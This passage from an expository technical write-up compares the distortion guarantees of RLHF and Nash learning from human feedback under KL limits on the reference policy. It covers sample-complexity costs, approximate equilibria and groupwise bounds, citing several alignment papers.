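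This bound is compatible with the exponential lower bound. In their full proof, Gölz and colleagues choose ε below e^(−2/η), where η is at most e^(−β). The log density ratio for c is therefore at least of order e^β, so βB is itself exponential in β. The logarithm of the ratio matters more than the ratio itself partly because of the KL budget. In the construction with three alternatives, the largest probability a permitted policy can give c shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(1/ε), so even a one-in-a-million reference probability has little effect.

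When the two distributions coincide, Oko and colleagues determine how the distortion of RLHF with clipping scales with β, up to a constant. Because the constant in their O(β) bound is unspecified, the bound gives no percentage at β = ln 99 to compare with Borda's guarantee of 21%. Their result also doesn't directly bound the distortion of the unclipped method that Gölz and colleagues studied.

The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes RLHF in the matched case as potentially nearly as useful on average as the best possible model. An O(β) bound supports that description only when β is small. When β is large, the bound places RLHF within a constant factor of the best guarantee available from such comparisons, but that guarantee may be a small fraction of the best average utility. The summary also describes the loss under a mismatch as relatively moderate unless the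 mismatch is extreme, which agrees with the calculation at β = 10.

B depends on which replies people compare, so a developer can influence it. Comparing replies from the reference policy keeps B small. Adding replies from a much stronger model or from human writers may help train the reward model on better answers, but it can increase B if the reference policy rarely produces similar ones.

### Nash learning within the same limits

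Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) is the form of maximal lotteries that trains a policy directly. It uses the same two-player game, but each player now chooses a policy within the permitted KL divergence from the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues prove that NLHF's distortion is at most κ for every reference policy, every KL limit and any pair frequencies, provided every pair has a nonzero frequency.

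The earlier proof for maximal lotteries also applies here because the best permitted policy is one of the NLHF policy's possible opponents. The proof requires the set of permitted policies to be closed and convex, so it also works with distance measures other than the KL divergence that give such a set.

In the example with a, b and c, the NLHF policy favours a over b because a wins their direct comparisons. RLHF has to infer how a and b compare from their results against c. With five alternatives in a chain, NLHF likewise relies on the rare comparisons between alternatives that are not neighbours.

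This advantage can require more data, because the important pairs may be rare. At β = 10, the exponential construction contains more than 88,000 alternatives, and only about one comparison in 3.9 billion is between a and b. The main term of the finite-sample error bound for NLHF has nearly the same form as Borda's, with a factor of 1/β instead of 1/β², so rare alternatives raise the number of people needed as steeply as they do for Borda.

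Choosing pairs during training can reduce the number of comparisons needed. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* analyses a learning algorithm that draws one alternative from its current policy and the other uniformly from the rest. For a given error, the number of comparisons its guarantee requires grows in proportion to m − 1, instead of m(m − 1)/2 when all pairs are equally common. With 100 alternatives, that is a 50-fold reduction. However, adaptive choice cannot improve the worst-case limit of κ, because every pair still has a win rate of one half in the populations that establish this limit.

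The algorithm finds only an approximate equilibrium. Suppose some permitted policy could beat the learned one by an average margin of ε, where the margin is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. The learned policy's average utility is then at least 1/κ times that of the best permitted policy, minus 2ε/β. At β = ln 99, a margin of 5 percentage points lowers this bound by about 0.02.

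NLHF also needs a model that estimates how often one reply beats another, including for pairs that nobody has compared, whereas a reward model scores one reply at a time. With a few fixed alternatives, a linear program can find the unconstrained equilibrium. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* explains that for open-ended text, training instead approaches an equilibrium through self-play, in which the policy competes against replies from its own earlier versions. The theorem describes the exact equilibrium, so the guarantee is weaker for a policy that only approximates it or learns from inaccurate win rates.

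Gölz and colleagues show that when a KL penalty replaces the strict limit, NLHF's policy still achieves at least 1/κ of the average utility of any policy that is no further from the reference than it is. A larger penalty makes this guarantee easier to meet, because fewer policies qualify for the comparison. A method that always returned the reference policy would meet it perfectly, because that policy would be compared only with itself. Gölz and colleagues therefore define distortion with a limit fixed in advance.

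The bound of κ can be much too pessimistic when one policy suits most people. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* compares the average utility people would get if each received their own favourite reply with the average utility of the best permitted common policy. If the difference is D, a policy that no permitted rival can beat falls short of the best permitted common policy by at most (κ − 1)D. If the two averages are 0.85 and 0.80 and β = ln 99, the general bound guarantees an average utility of 0.34, while the sharper one guarantees 0.73. A tight KL limit weakens the sharper guarantee, because the first average includes the full utility of people's favourite replies even when the policy cannot produce them.
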